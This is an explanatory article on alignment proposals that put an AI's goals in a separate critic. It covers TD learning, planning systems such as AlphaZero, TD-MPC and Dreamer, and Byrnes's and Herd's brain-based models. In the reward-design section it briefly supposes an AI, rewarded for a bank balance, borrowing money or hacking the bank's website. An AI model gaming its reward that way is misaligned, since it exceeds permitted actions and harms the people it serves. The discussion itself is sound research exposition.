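# Aligning a planning AI with a separate critic

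## The parts of the system and where the idea comes from

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The usual methods act on the whole system at once. People reward or correct its behaviour and rely on training to produce the right goals somewhere in the network. A smaller group of proposals splits the system into a planner, which generates thoughts, plans or actions, and a separate critic, which scores them. The system acts on those that score well. Developers put the goals into the critic, which they can write by hand, train separately, or edit after the rest of the system has learned.

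A car's navigation app works a little like a planning AI with a separate critic. It holds a map, generates candidate routes and ranks them by a score, such as minutes of driving plus a penalty for tolls. A driver who ticks "avoid motorways" changes the ranking, and therefore the next route, without changing the map or the route finder. The app doesn't have to learn the preference from feedback on many drives. It also has the weakness that opponents of the approach worry about. If the score includes only minutes, a good route finder will sometimes pick a farm track that saves forty seconds, and a better one will find more such tracks. A critic for a general-purpose AI would have to score any plan against something as hard to write down as human welfare, and people disagree about whether the approach would still work.

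### The parts

The planner proposes actions or plans, and the critic scores them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, an older word for the part that picks actions is "actor". The world model is the learned part that predicts what would follow from an action or plan. The reward function is the rule that gives reward for what has happened, and a critic may learn from that reward. A policy is a set of learned habits that the system acts on without a new evaluation by the critic.

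Max H's *Steering systems* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, combines most of these parts in a sketch of a hypothetical AI. Given a state of the world and an action, a "world modeler" predicts the next state and lists the actions available there. An evaluation function scores any state. A planner picks the few actions worth exploring further, and a few lines of code combine the three into a search for a high-scoring future. Max H leaves the form of the evaluation function open. It could be a network trained on states that people have scored, a formula, or a person who reads descriptions of possible worlds and rates them. Such a system needs a reward function only if some part of it, such as the critic, learns from reward.

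The critic can share a network with the actor and still count as separate. Seth Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, notes that the critics in leading game-playing systems are "heads", sets of output connections on top of a network that the actor also uses. The critic can therefore draw on everything the network has learned. The weights that turn this knowledge into a score, and the signal that trains those weights, must stay separate from the actor. If the actor's learning rule could also adjust the critic, the quickest way to get a better score would be to make the critic give everything the highest score.

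### Reward and value

Value is the critic's estimate of future reward, whereas reward is given for what has just happened. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrate the difference in lecture slides with a car in a valley. The engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so the car has to back up the opposite slope first to build up speed. At each step the system can thrust forwards, thrust backwards or do nothing, and it receives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the goal.

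Reward is thus the same everywhere short of the goal and does not indicate which way to go, but value does. If later rewards are not discounted, the value of a position is minus the number of steps left, so a car ten steps from the goal has a value of −10. A car high on the wrong slope, about to roll back with speed, has a higher value than one standing still at the bottom, although both have just received a reward of −1.

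The critic has to learn these values from experience, and the simplest way is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step the critic revises its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the state the system was in, and s′ the state it is in one step later.
- V(s) is the critic's current estimate of the value of s. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate.
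- r is the reward received on the way from s to s′.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ nears 1 the system becomes more far-sighted, as Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short introduction to the field. At γ = 0.9, putting a reward off by ten steps cuts its weight to about a third.
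- α (alpha) is the step size, also between 0 and 1, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

The quantity in square brackets, the TD error, is the difference between the old estimate, V(s), and a slightly better informed one, r + γV(s′), which includes one step of real experience. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the update as moving the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new target.

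Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another "bootstrapping". *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that it lets the critic learn at every step, without waiting for the complete outcome and without a model of the environment. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that bootstrapped estimates are biased but have less random scatter than estimates based on the final result. If the critic overrates s′, it will then overrate s too, so the mistake spreads backwards to the states that lead to s′.

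In an example from Herd's post, an experimenter switches on a red light exactly three seconds before giving a hungry mouse a food pellet. If the wait counts as one step, the pellet is worth 1, the light's value starts at 0 and α is 0.5, then under the rule the first pellet produces an error of 1 and raises the light's value to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5 and raises the value to 0.75, and the third raises it to 0.875. By the fourth trial the pellet is little surprise, with an error of only 0.125. The light now produces the larger error, about 0.8 at γ = 0.9, provided the dark cage before it still has a value near zero.

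Dopamine, a chemical messenger, follows roughly this course in real animals. Herd reports that as an animal learns, it releases more dopamine at the light and less at the pellet. When the light predicts a pellet only half the time, about half the dopamine is released at the light and half at the pellet. The match is imperfect because the response also scales with recent experience, so four pellets produce a smaller response in an animal that has recently had ten. Herd concludes that people are not maximising any single quantity.

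Herd extrapolates a long way from this. He proposes that human preferences in general, including a preference for freedom, are largely a critic's estimates of discounted future reward. He acknowledges that the direct evidence is thin. Most of the good experiments are on animals and involve short, simple predictions, and the human data are merely consistent with the idea.

### Three jobs for a critic

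A critic can be used to train the actor. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the learning algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it, and when it turns out worse, less likely. This is the ordinary actor-critic method, which *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as combining value estimation with direct updates to the policy. After training, an engineer could delete the critic without changing how the system behaves.

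A system can also use its critic to choose among plans when it decides what to do. The planner suggests several moves, the world model predicts where each would lead, the critic scores the predicted outcomes, and the system takes the move whose outcome scores best. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses its critic this way when it looks a few moves ahead. Without the critic, the search would have no basis for choosing one move over another. Changing the critic can change the next move without any retraining of the planner.

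A critic can instead veto plans, approving or blocking each one once it is finished. A veto can only remove plans, so whatever produced the plan still determines what the system tries to do. Choosing by score pulls the system towards whatever the critic rates highest, whereas a veto only requires a plan to meet a minimum standard. This difference matters a good deal when the critic makes errors.

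Proposals for alignment by critic rely on the critic to choose and veto plans. If the critic only trains the planner, the goals end up in the planner's weights, mixed with its skills, which the proposals are meant to avoid. One critic may do more than one job. Herd's critic, for example, would direct decisions that involve looking ahead and, over time, also train new habits.

In the comments under Herd's post, one reader questioned how much of behaviour such a critic would govern. The reader pointed out that heroin would excite the reward system enormously, yet most people do not want it. The reader argued that this aversion is learned over a lifetime and sits in the actor, so studying the reward circuitry alone would never reveal it. Herd replied that a person who thinks ahead scores the whole predicted outcome, including withdrawal and degradation, and that the critic then directly controls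 the choice. He granted that the critic may play no part in a habitual act until the act is over, if even then.

Distinguishing reward from value resolves some of this disagreement, since the reader was talking mostly about circuitry that issues reward, and Herd about learned estimates of value. But Herd's answer depends on the consequences coming to mind, because the critic can't score withdrawal if the planner never brings it up.

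### Training goals in directly

The rival approach is to reward or correct behaviour and rely on the whole network to acquire the intended goal. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's answers, and training then adjusts the entire model towards the answers they preferred. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) examines how hard it would be to give a future, more general system its goals through this kind of fine-tuning.

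The approach has two known weaknesses. Developers may specify the reward badly, so that it reinforces something that only resembles what they wanted. Even with a well-specified reward, there may be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. Researchers have seen this in trained systems. Herd, in *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), thinks both weaknesses are serious for abstract goals. A developer who rewards instances of "human flourishing" is hoping that the network infers the right concept from those examples.

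Making the critic a separate part removes neither weakness. A critic that learns from a bad reward function will learn bad values, and a neural-network critic can misjudge situations unlike those it was trained on. The system's alignment therefore depends a good deal on where the critic gets its goals.

### A short history

The actor-critic arrangement is about as old as modern reinforcement learning. In the early 1980s researchers tried it on the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the only feedback is a failure signal when the pole tips too far. The critic turned that rare signal into guidance at every step. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s learned values for board positions and reached world-class play by choosing moves that led to positions with high values. Meanwhile, neuroscientists found that dopamine behaves much like a TD error, which made the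 brain a second source of ideas about actors and critics.

Steven Byrnes brought this material to alignment. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes him as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Between January and May 2022 he published a fifteen-part series on "brain-like AGI", a future artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, and most of the functions they might write would produce a system indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes announced a substantial revision of the series in January 2026. His announcement, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, still calls the choice of reward function an open problem.

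In March 2023 Byrnes also proposed a plan for editing the critic of such a system after the system has learned about the world. Herd, who had spent years building computational models of the brain's decision systems, made a similar case that year. He called the critic "a handle for alignment", a single part with a readable output and weights that people could train or even set by hand. He also listed problems this would leave unsolved, including how to identify the right concepts inside the network, how to say what people really want, and how to keep the system's values from shifting later.

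Herd's post of January 2024 widened the idea by grouping Byrnes's plan with two others. One would redirect a search process found inside a trained network, and the other would state goals in plain language to an agent built on a language model. In all three, people select a goal from what the system already knows, whereas reward training would have to build the goal from examples. Byrnes and Herd were both writing about general intelligences that did not exist, so their case rests on neuroscience, analogy with smaller systems and reasoning about designs.

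### Three meanings of "steering"

The word "steering" has three meanings in this literature. Max H uses "steering system" to mean a whole goal-directed AI, which is anything that takes a set of available actions and a specification of outcomes and chooses actions that lead towards those outcomes. The chess program Stockfish is a steering system within the domain of chess. A single text completion by a language model probably isn't one, but a short script that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to outside tools may turn it into one.

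Max H worries that because the parts are separate, one researcher could create something dangerous by plugging in a stronger world modeler or a bad evaluation function, even if every part is safe on its own. Making the evaluation function easy to set also makes it easy to set badly.

In September 2023 Herd narrowed the term to a steering subsystem, meaning the parts that direct a system towards goals, including the critic. He agreed that adding such parts makes an AI more capable and so more dangerous. But he also saw an advantage, because people would have less to align than the whole system.

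Byrnes had been using a similar phrase since 2022 with a different meaning. In Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026), the Steering Subsystem is the innate part of the brain that issues reward, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem contains everything that learns from scratch, including the amygdala. Herd assigns the critic's work to the amygdala and the areas around it, so the amygdala counts as steering in Herd's terms but as learning in Byrnes's.

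Byrnes and Herd use "steering subsystem" differently, so changing it involves different work in each case. Rewriting Byrnes's Steering Subsystem means changing the rule that issues reward and waiting for the critic to learn from it, whereas editing the critic in Herd's steering subsystem changes the learned scores directly.

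## How a critic directs a planner's choices

When a critic chooses among plans, the system makes each decision by proposing plans, predicting their outcomes, scoring them and acting. Its parts then learn from what happens, and the loop repeats. Each step depends on the one before it, so an early fault can lead to a bad choice even if the critic is sound.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a robot has to clear dirty dishes from a kitchen table. The planner takes the current situation as input and outputs a short list of options: pick up all the plates in one stack, carry the nearest cup to the sink, or fetch a tray first. The critic can only choose from this list. If the planner never proposes fetching a tray, the critic can't choose that plan, even if it would score it highly.

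Good options are hard to find by chance. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one action out of ten is right at every step and any other leads to a dead end. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has about a 63% chance of finding the right one if it is three actions long. If it is ten actions long, the chance is about one in ten million, even with a perfect world model and a perfect critic. Practical planners therefore get some of their options from a trained policy. *MODIP* (2026), a method for controlling robots, mixes action sequences from such a policy with random ones.

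The world model takes in the current state and one option, and predicts the next state and often the reward. For plan A, it predicts a tall stack of plates in the robot's gripper and no reward yet. Its accuracy depends on its training data, so a world model trained only on examples of people carrying plates safely may never predict a dropped stack. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford, describes this problem with a robot that opens ziploc bags. The first world model was trained only on demonstrations, and it could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the bag's slider. It predicted more accurately after further training on recordings of robots' own attempts, including the failures.

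The critic takes the predicted state and outputs its value, V(s′). The system multiplies this value by the discount factor γ and adds the predicted reward, r, to score the plan as r + γV(s′). Temporal-difference learning uses the same expression as its target. With γ at 0.9, the three plans might score as follows.

| Plan | Reward now | Critic's value for the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pick up the whole stack | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
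| B: carry one cup | 4 | 3 | 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7 |
| C: fetch a tray | 0 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

The robot picks up the stack. Suppose its developers then decide that the critic overrates tall stacks of plates, and they cut that value from 10 to 5. Plan A's score drops to 4.5, and the next time the robot faces a full table it fetches the tray. Nobody has retrained the planner or the world model. Any value below 9 would have had the same effect, but a cut to 9.5 would have changed nothing, because plan A would still have scored higher.

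A policy trained to pick up the stack would keep picking it up until developers retrained it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* calls the robot's method "decision-time planning" and lists quick adaptation as one of its main advantages, provided the world model is accurate.

Editing the critic changes only part of a plan's score, though. Most of plan B's 6.7 comes from the predicted reward of 4, so developers who wanted the robot to stop bothering with single cups would probably have to change the reward as well.

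Once the system has chosen a plan, it acts. Many systems carry out only the first part and then plan again from wherever they end up, which limits the damage from a bad prediction.

The last step uses the reward and the state that actually followed to compute corrections to the parts. Suppose the developers had made no edit and the robot dropped the stack, for a reward of −4, and that the critic gives a floor covered in broken plates a value of 0. With a step size of 0.5, the learning rule cuts the value of holding the stack from 10 to 3. The robot would then have switched to the tray without anyone's help, but only after breaking the plates. This kind of learning corrects values only for things the robot tries. If the critic had wrongly given the tray a value of 2, a robot that always took the best-scoring plan might never have fetched a tray and discovered the error.

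### Herd's three kinds of steering

Herd describes three ways that people, and potentially AI systems, direct their behaviour towards goals. In the simplest, the critic only trains habits, such as opening the fridge on the way past without being hungry. These habits tend to be brittle, but with enough practice they can become sensitive to circumstances, so that a person who is full walks past the fridge. Herd hesitates to call this sort of critic a steering subsystem because it only helps reward shape behaviour during training.

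In the second kind, the critic scores predicted outcomes and the system acts on the scores, as the kitchen robot does. Herd sees this as the beginning of what people ordinarily call agency. The system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

In the third, the system adopts an explicit goal, such as going to the shop for a snack, and plans around it. It can work backwards from the goal to the actions that would achieve it, and split a big task into subgoals. Language-model agents do a version of this when the model is prompted for a plan and the agent then works on each step separately.

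The critic still plays a part in this third kind. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd has it evaluate subgoals too, such as writing one function of a larger program. He calls letting a system choose its own subgoals "terrifyingly dangerous", since no clear line separates them from final goals, but he thinks systems that do so will be more capable.

An edit to the critic would affect these kinds of steering at different speeds. It would change the next choice of a system that scores outcomes, but would change habits only through further training. A system that has already adopted an explicit goal might keep pursuing it for some time before scoring it again.

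### Tree search and learned world models

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows the second kind of steering in a working system. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), which applies the same method to analyzing security protocols, describes AlphaZero as an actor-critic design. The policy head proposes promising moves and the value head evaluates positions. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It follows promising moves down to a position it has not yet examined, gets that position's score from the value head, and passes the score back up to the moves that led there. The program visits moves with good scores more often, and it normally plays the move it has visited most.

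AlphaZero trains its policy head to match the search's visit counts and its value head to predict the result of the finished game. The critic's estimates influence those visit counts, so changing the critic could change the next move at once and, with more training, would also change the moves the policy head suggests.

AlphaZero needs no learned world model because the rules of chess and Go determine exactly what follows from each move. MuZero (2020) learned a model instead. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the model's three functions: one turns an observation into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state after an action, and a third predicts reward, value and policy. DeepMind trained all three on predictions that matter for planning, without requiring the model to reconstruct its observations. This is efficient, but it may limit later uses of the critic, which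 can only score what the internal states represent. MuZero's states may leave out things that have no bearing on winning.

TD-MPC (2022) and its successor TD-MPC2 brought a similar loop to simulated robot bodies, where actions are continuous and a tree of separate moves doesn't fit. The planner samples whole sequences of actions, usually about three steps long, and uses the best ones to guide the next round of sampling. Chang and colleagues give the formula that scores a sequence. For three steps it is:

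score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q

The r terms are the rewards that a learned part of the system predicts for each step, and Q is the critic's value for the final state. If γ is 0.9, each reward is 1 and the final value is 10, the rewards contribute 2.71 to the score and the critic contributes 7.29, or nearly three quarters. The critic's share is this large because the search is so short.

An engineer editing such a critic would also find more than one copy of it. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), which builds on TD-MPC, explains that one set of critics scores the planner's final states and another provides the training targets. If the engineer changed only the first set, further training would probably pull it back towards the second.

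Dreamer (2020) has the same parts but combines them differently. *LaLa-World* (2026) notes that Dreamer trains an actor and a critic on imagined sequences of events, whereas MuZero and TD-MPC use their value predictions to support planning. Dreamer's critic is therefore of Herd's first kind, even though the system has a sophisticated world model.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the latest version, Dreamer 4, to look for diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recordings of people playing. The agent practiced entirely inside the world model. In hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent built by adapting Google's Gemma 3 model to imitate the recordings. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of games. It runs its trained policy while it plays, so editing its critic after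 training would not change what it does. Its developers wrote the series of subgoals it follows.

### What the critic adds in recent systems

Some of the strongest recent systems in which a critic guides the search are in automated mathematics. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that uses tree search with a learned value function to tackle problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *NanoProof* (2026) is an open system closely modelled on AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover. Its actor suggests a proof step, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, carries it out. The critic then estimates how deep the rest of the proof will be, and a lower depth scores better.

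Mathematics is an unusually safe place to use a critic because Lean's predictions are exact and it rejects invalid steps regardless of their score. A bad critic can waste a lot of computing time, but it can't get a false proof accepted. There would be no such check on a critic that scored plans by their effect on human welfare.

*Aristotle* also shows that a planner and its critic can be barely separate. The same model proposes steps and estimates their value, using the same prompt except for a marker that indicates the task. Retraining the critic therefore risks changing the planner too.

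Some robotics researchers have measured the critic's effect by removing it. *TACTIC* (2026) describes a robot arm that uses touch as well as vision. The arm succeeded in a maze in 6 out of 10 trials with its value function, which acts as the critic, and in 2 out of 10 without it. With so few trials, chance could explain much of the difference.

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) suggests why a critic would help. An agent observes an expert and learns a cost function that penalises states unlike the expert's, while a critic estimates the value of what comes after the plan ends. Without the critic, many agents that started facing the wrong way drove randomly and never got back on course, because the cost function gave little guidance so far from anything the expert had done. Planning with the critic alone improved quickly but was very unstable,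 so the system needed both the cost function and the critic.

*Cosmos Policy* describes a robot system in which a policy proposes several actions and a second copy of the model, trained further on 648 recorded attempts, predicts and scores their outcomes. For each action, this copy generates three possible futures and scores each one five times. On two difficult tasks, putting sweets in a bowl and putting one in a ziploc bag, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points over the policy alone. The extra training had improved both the world model and the critic, so the gain comes from both. Because the scoring copy is separate, developers can retrain it without changing the policy.

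An independent test in *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from the critic. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, Cosmos Policy succeeded 66.8% of the time when it used the critic's values to choose among four candidate actions, and 65.9% when it took a single candidate. The difference is too small to show that the critic helped.

To measure how much a better critic could have helped, Yuan and colleagues went back to 48 decision points and tried 16 candidate actions at each. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and perfect choices would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. At 42 of the 48 points, either every candidate succeeded or every candidate failed, so no critic could have affected the result. At the other six, most candidates failed, and choosing by the scores under test often missed the ones that succeeded.

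The two findings are compatible. Yuan and colleagues used the original model's value estimates, whereas the gain in *Cosmos Policy* came after training on real attempts and was measured on tasks its developers chose because the policy struggled with them. A critic seems useful when the options really differ and when it has been trained on enough failures to recognise one.

Comparisons between planning and acting on habit suggest the same thing, though they measure the effect of look-ahead as a whole rather than the critic's share of it. *World Models* reports that TD-MPC2 beat DreamerV3 by more than 40% on average across 17 tasks for a simulated humanoid, but the two systems also differ in other ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) gives a closer comparison from Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Against the world's top player, an AI called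 Ataraxos won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3 using its policy alone. With search it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, although its opponent had by then had fifty games to study its style.

Search doesn't always help. Chang and colleagues added the same search procedure to two similar systems, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 improved on nearly all tasks but MR.Q got worse, although their world models were about equally accurate. They blame the critic's errors, because search tends to select actions whose value the critic overestimates.

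Trained habits can also perform well without any search. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for an online strategy game by having it play against itself. It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This weakens Herd's hope that developers will want powerful critics to improve performance. Where trained habits are good enough, developers may build systems that make decisions without a critic, so there would be none to edit at that stage.

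### Dopamine as a critic's signal

Herd thinks evolution has already built a system with a powerful critic. In his summary of the research, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, function like the actor, while dopamine carries the signal from the critic, which is in and around the amygdala.

Some of the evidence goes beyond mice and food pellets. Monkeys release dopamine when they are about to find out how much water they will get, even though knowing doesn't change the amount or the odds. In people, brain scans show activity that matches dopamine release when they receive money or a social reward. However, some dopamine neurons fire at a punishment, when the theory predicts they should pause. Herd suggests that this may draw attention to what caused the punishment, so the animal can avoid it next time.

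The experiments with lights and pellets mainly show that an animal forms a prediction and that a signal appears when the prediction is wrong. This is good evidence for a critic that trains habits, but weaker evidence for one that chooses between plans, which the alignment proposals require. To support the idea of a critic that chooses between plans, Herd cites introspection and signs that dopamine tracks the value of whichever option an animal is considering.

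Herd acknowledges that precise measurements exist only for short, easy predictions in animals, not for complex tasks or abstract ideas. Researchers put electrodes into human brains only when a patient needs them for treatment. The idea that the same brain system evaluates a career plan is therefore an extrapolation.

Extrapolating from a mouse waiting for a pellet to a person thinking about freedom also introduces a problem. If the thought of freedom triggers dopamine, a person could get the reward by daydreaming and never do anything. Herd answers that a critic can learn to tell a plan from a fantasy, much as rodents learn that a red light brings no pellet when a blue light is also on.

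One commenter did not see how this solved the problem, doubted that a critic able to attach value to anything could work, and thought that built-in social motives probably keep human values in place. Herd replied that imagined rewards produce a weaker signal than real ones. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be hungry by evening, so the critic will lower its estimate. AlphaZero avoids the difficulty because its critic learns from the results of finished games, and good positions that occur only in the search do not count as wins.

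### How much behaviour the critic governs

Even if dopamine is a critic's signal, the critic may control only part of what people do. The reader who brought up heroin under Herd's post also argued that a person's learned aversion to the drug can contradict how the critic that shaped the aversion would respond if the person tried heroin. If that person became an addict, the new preference would be in the actor as well.

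The reader also offered an explanation for why people don't always value what the critic rewards. The critic starts out with very little knowledge, so it could not simply have evolved to reward the right adult behaviour. It had to give a series of small rewards that led our ancestors towards useful habits, and people needn't value those small rewards themselves.

Herd agreed with much of this. He wrote that the actor controls much of behaviour but does what the critic trained it to do, so the critic is in charge "minus generalization errors". He expected an addict's new preference to show up in both parts, probably in the critic first. He estimated that the critic governs the vast majority of mammalian behaviour.

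He claims that the critic directly controls a choice when someone thinks ahead, but the scoring rule shows that this depends on how far ahead they look. Suppose a dose of heroin is worth 8 now and the critic values a life of addiction at −20. With γ at 0.9, a person who foresees addiction gives the dose a score of −10 and turns it down. A person with the same critic but a world model that predicts only a pleasant evening, with nothing of value after it, gives the dose a score of 8.

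Neither side had data on how many decisions involve looking ahead, so we can't tell from the exchange how far the critic's control extends in people. Herd's concession about generalisation errors matters more than he suggests, because goal misgeneralisation is an error of this kind and one of the main reasons not to trust trained habits. But the reader's argument about innate reward is weaker against a plan to edit learned values in a system that already knows a lot about the world. Herd said the key question was whether such a late edit is possible.

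Developers could also build an AI system that, unlike people, makes every important decision through look-ahead, where the critic has direct control. But look-ahead is slow. With planning switched on, Cosmos Policy takes about five seconds to choose two seconds of movement. Developers who need a faster robot will let it act on habit more often, and editing the critic won't change those habits until someone retrains them.

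## Hand-coding the reward from which the critic learns

Developers can give a critic its goals by writing a fixed reward function and letting the critic learn from the rewards. The function may be only a few lines of code, but it largely determines what the system ends up trying to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a program like AlphaZero learning the board game Othello. The program gets better and better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but better and better at losing if its programmers swap the two numbers.

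A board game has an exact rule for who won, so the reward is easy to write. In other tasks, a reward that matches the real aim often comes too rarely for a system to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that experts then typically use ad hoc trial and error to design a substitute that gives reward more often. The results can be poor. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them, even though driving is a narrow task compared with looking after human welfare.

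Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He looks for ideas in the human brain, whose built-in rewards lead people to care about one another at least some of the time.

### Byrnes's model of the brain

In Byrnes's model, more than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch. Early in life this part produces useless output, such as twitches. Over the years it builds a model of the world, comes up with plans and learns to predict how well they will turn out.

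The remaining part, under 10%, follows evolved rules encoded in the genome. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares them to the lines in tax software that attach a particular form whenever the customer is in California. One such rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another produces hunger when food is lacking and rewards the cortex for finding something to eat. The learning part is much the same in squirrels and humans, but the squirrel's innate part rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social status. Byrnes admits that this example is oversimplified.

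The innate part needs its own sensory processing. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't wire them to the escape response. Instead, a separate, mostly innate visual area called the superior colliculus detects the shape and triggers the escape.

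Byrnes connects the two parts with what he calls thought assessors. These are learned circuits that predict how the innate part is about to respond to whatever the animal is thinking. A fear of spiders could develop like this:

1. A spider runs across the floor. An innate detector for small scuttling things fires, and the innate part makes the heart race.
2. At that moment the learning part is active in some pattern that represents the spider, the corner of the cellar and so on.
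3. A thought assessor receives this pattern as input and tries to predict the racing heart. If its prediction is wrong, it strengthens the inputs that would have helped and weakens those that misled it.
4. Later, someone says there is a spider behind the sofa. The detector sees nothing, but the thought activates much of the same pattern, so the assessor predicts a racing heart.
5. The innate part accepts the prediction, and the heart races.

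Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that the brain has many built-in cost functions, describes the model in Asterisk. There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, each predicting a different signal, such as crying or fleeing. One of them, the critic, predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

The other assessors matter because they can change the reward itself. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers a case where only the critic can generalise from a visible spider to a hidden one. The critic would at first give the hidden spider a low value, but the reward function would issue no penalty while the spider was out of sight. The critic would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine, and a frightened person could solve the problem by closing their eyes. If an assessor feeds the reward function, the thought of a hidden spider produces a penalty, so the critic keeps treating it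 as bad.

Marblestone lists some findings that fit the model. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's model needs the most built-in detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note matched an older tutor's song better than expected, so the bird's reward depends on comparing its song with a memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

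These findings support the idea that brains contain many specialised teaching signals, some of which depend on learned information. They are weaker evidence for the particular wiring Byrnes proposes. Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

### Why nobody can write a rule for human flourishing

A programmer can write a rule that rewards sugar on the tongue because a sensor can detect sugar, but no sensor detects human flourishing. An AI that learns about the world will probably form a concept of flourishing, but only as a pattern in a huge learned world model. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes the entries in such a model as unlabelled, along the lines of "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

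The programmer has the same problem as the mouse's genome. The programmer writes the reward function before the network has learned anything, so the network has no concept of flourishing for the function to refer to. This is an example of what cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem, the general difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. This difficulty is one reason Byrnes has also proposed editing the critic directly, after the concept has formed.

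Programmers can easily write rewards for things that are simple to measure, and Byrnes expects them to do so. His example is a reward for increasing a bank account's balance. He thinks this would work well while the AI was not very capable, and would earn its developers money and publications. It would fail once the AI could find other ways to raise the balance, such as borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website.

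Byrnes thinks intelligence alone wouldn't prevent this. He points to highly capable people who lack the usual social instincts and can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or fair, but aren't motivated by the answers. He therefore expects an AI without some equivalent of social instincts to understand human welfare but be indifferent to it. Since developers can build a capable system without working out how compassion functions in the brain, he expects most of them to leave that work until last.

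### How social instincts may get round the problem

Human brains seem to have solved some version of this problem. People feel ashamed in front of a colleague they admire, although no innate rule could contain the concept of a colleague. Byrnes hypothesizes that this works through the same components as the fear of spiders.

Suppose Zoe walks into the room. Innate detectors for human faces and voices switch on a signal in the steering part that means, roughly, "this thought is about a person". Thought assessors learn to predict this signal, so later the thought of Zoe can switch it on even when she isn't there.

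The signal also shifts the brain's attention, for a fraction of a second, from the state of its own body to Zoe. The brain's model of feelings normally tracks what its owner feels. Without input from the body, it settles on the feeling that best fits the rest of the scene, which is how Zoe seems to feel. An assessor that has learned to recognise its owner's distress now responds to Zoe's. The innate part therefore receives one signal that the thought is about a person and another that somebody is in distress, and it can use both without any concept of Zoe.

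If the assessor kept learning during these moments, it would gradually stop responding to Zoe's distress, because her distress doesn't come with distress in the assessor's own body. Byrnes proposes that the brain sets the learning rate to zero at such times and raises it again when attention returns to the body.

What the innate part does with the signal depends on whether it has marked Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, but it works roughly like a multiplication:

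reward ≈ stakes × friendliness × how good Zoe seems to feel

If friendliness is +1, the stakes are 2 and Zoe's mood is −3, the reward is −6, so her distress feels bad. If friendliness is −1, the same distress gives a reward of +6. The same circuit therefore produces both compassion and spite. Byrnes thinks it also explains the desire to be liked, because it responds most strongly to eye contact, and people who make eye contact with you are usually thinking about you.

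Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the assessors, and fairly confident about the control of attention and the reading of feelings. He describes the specific social circuits as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". In experiments, rats free trapped companions, but only those they are friendly with. Byrnes notes that a simpler mechanism could explain this kind of behaviour, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat squeak happily. Studies in mice have found circuits in the hypothalamus that affect loneliness and mating. These studies show that the area helps control social behaviour, but they don't test whether the brain reads other people's feelings in the way he suggests.

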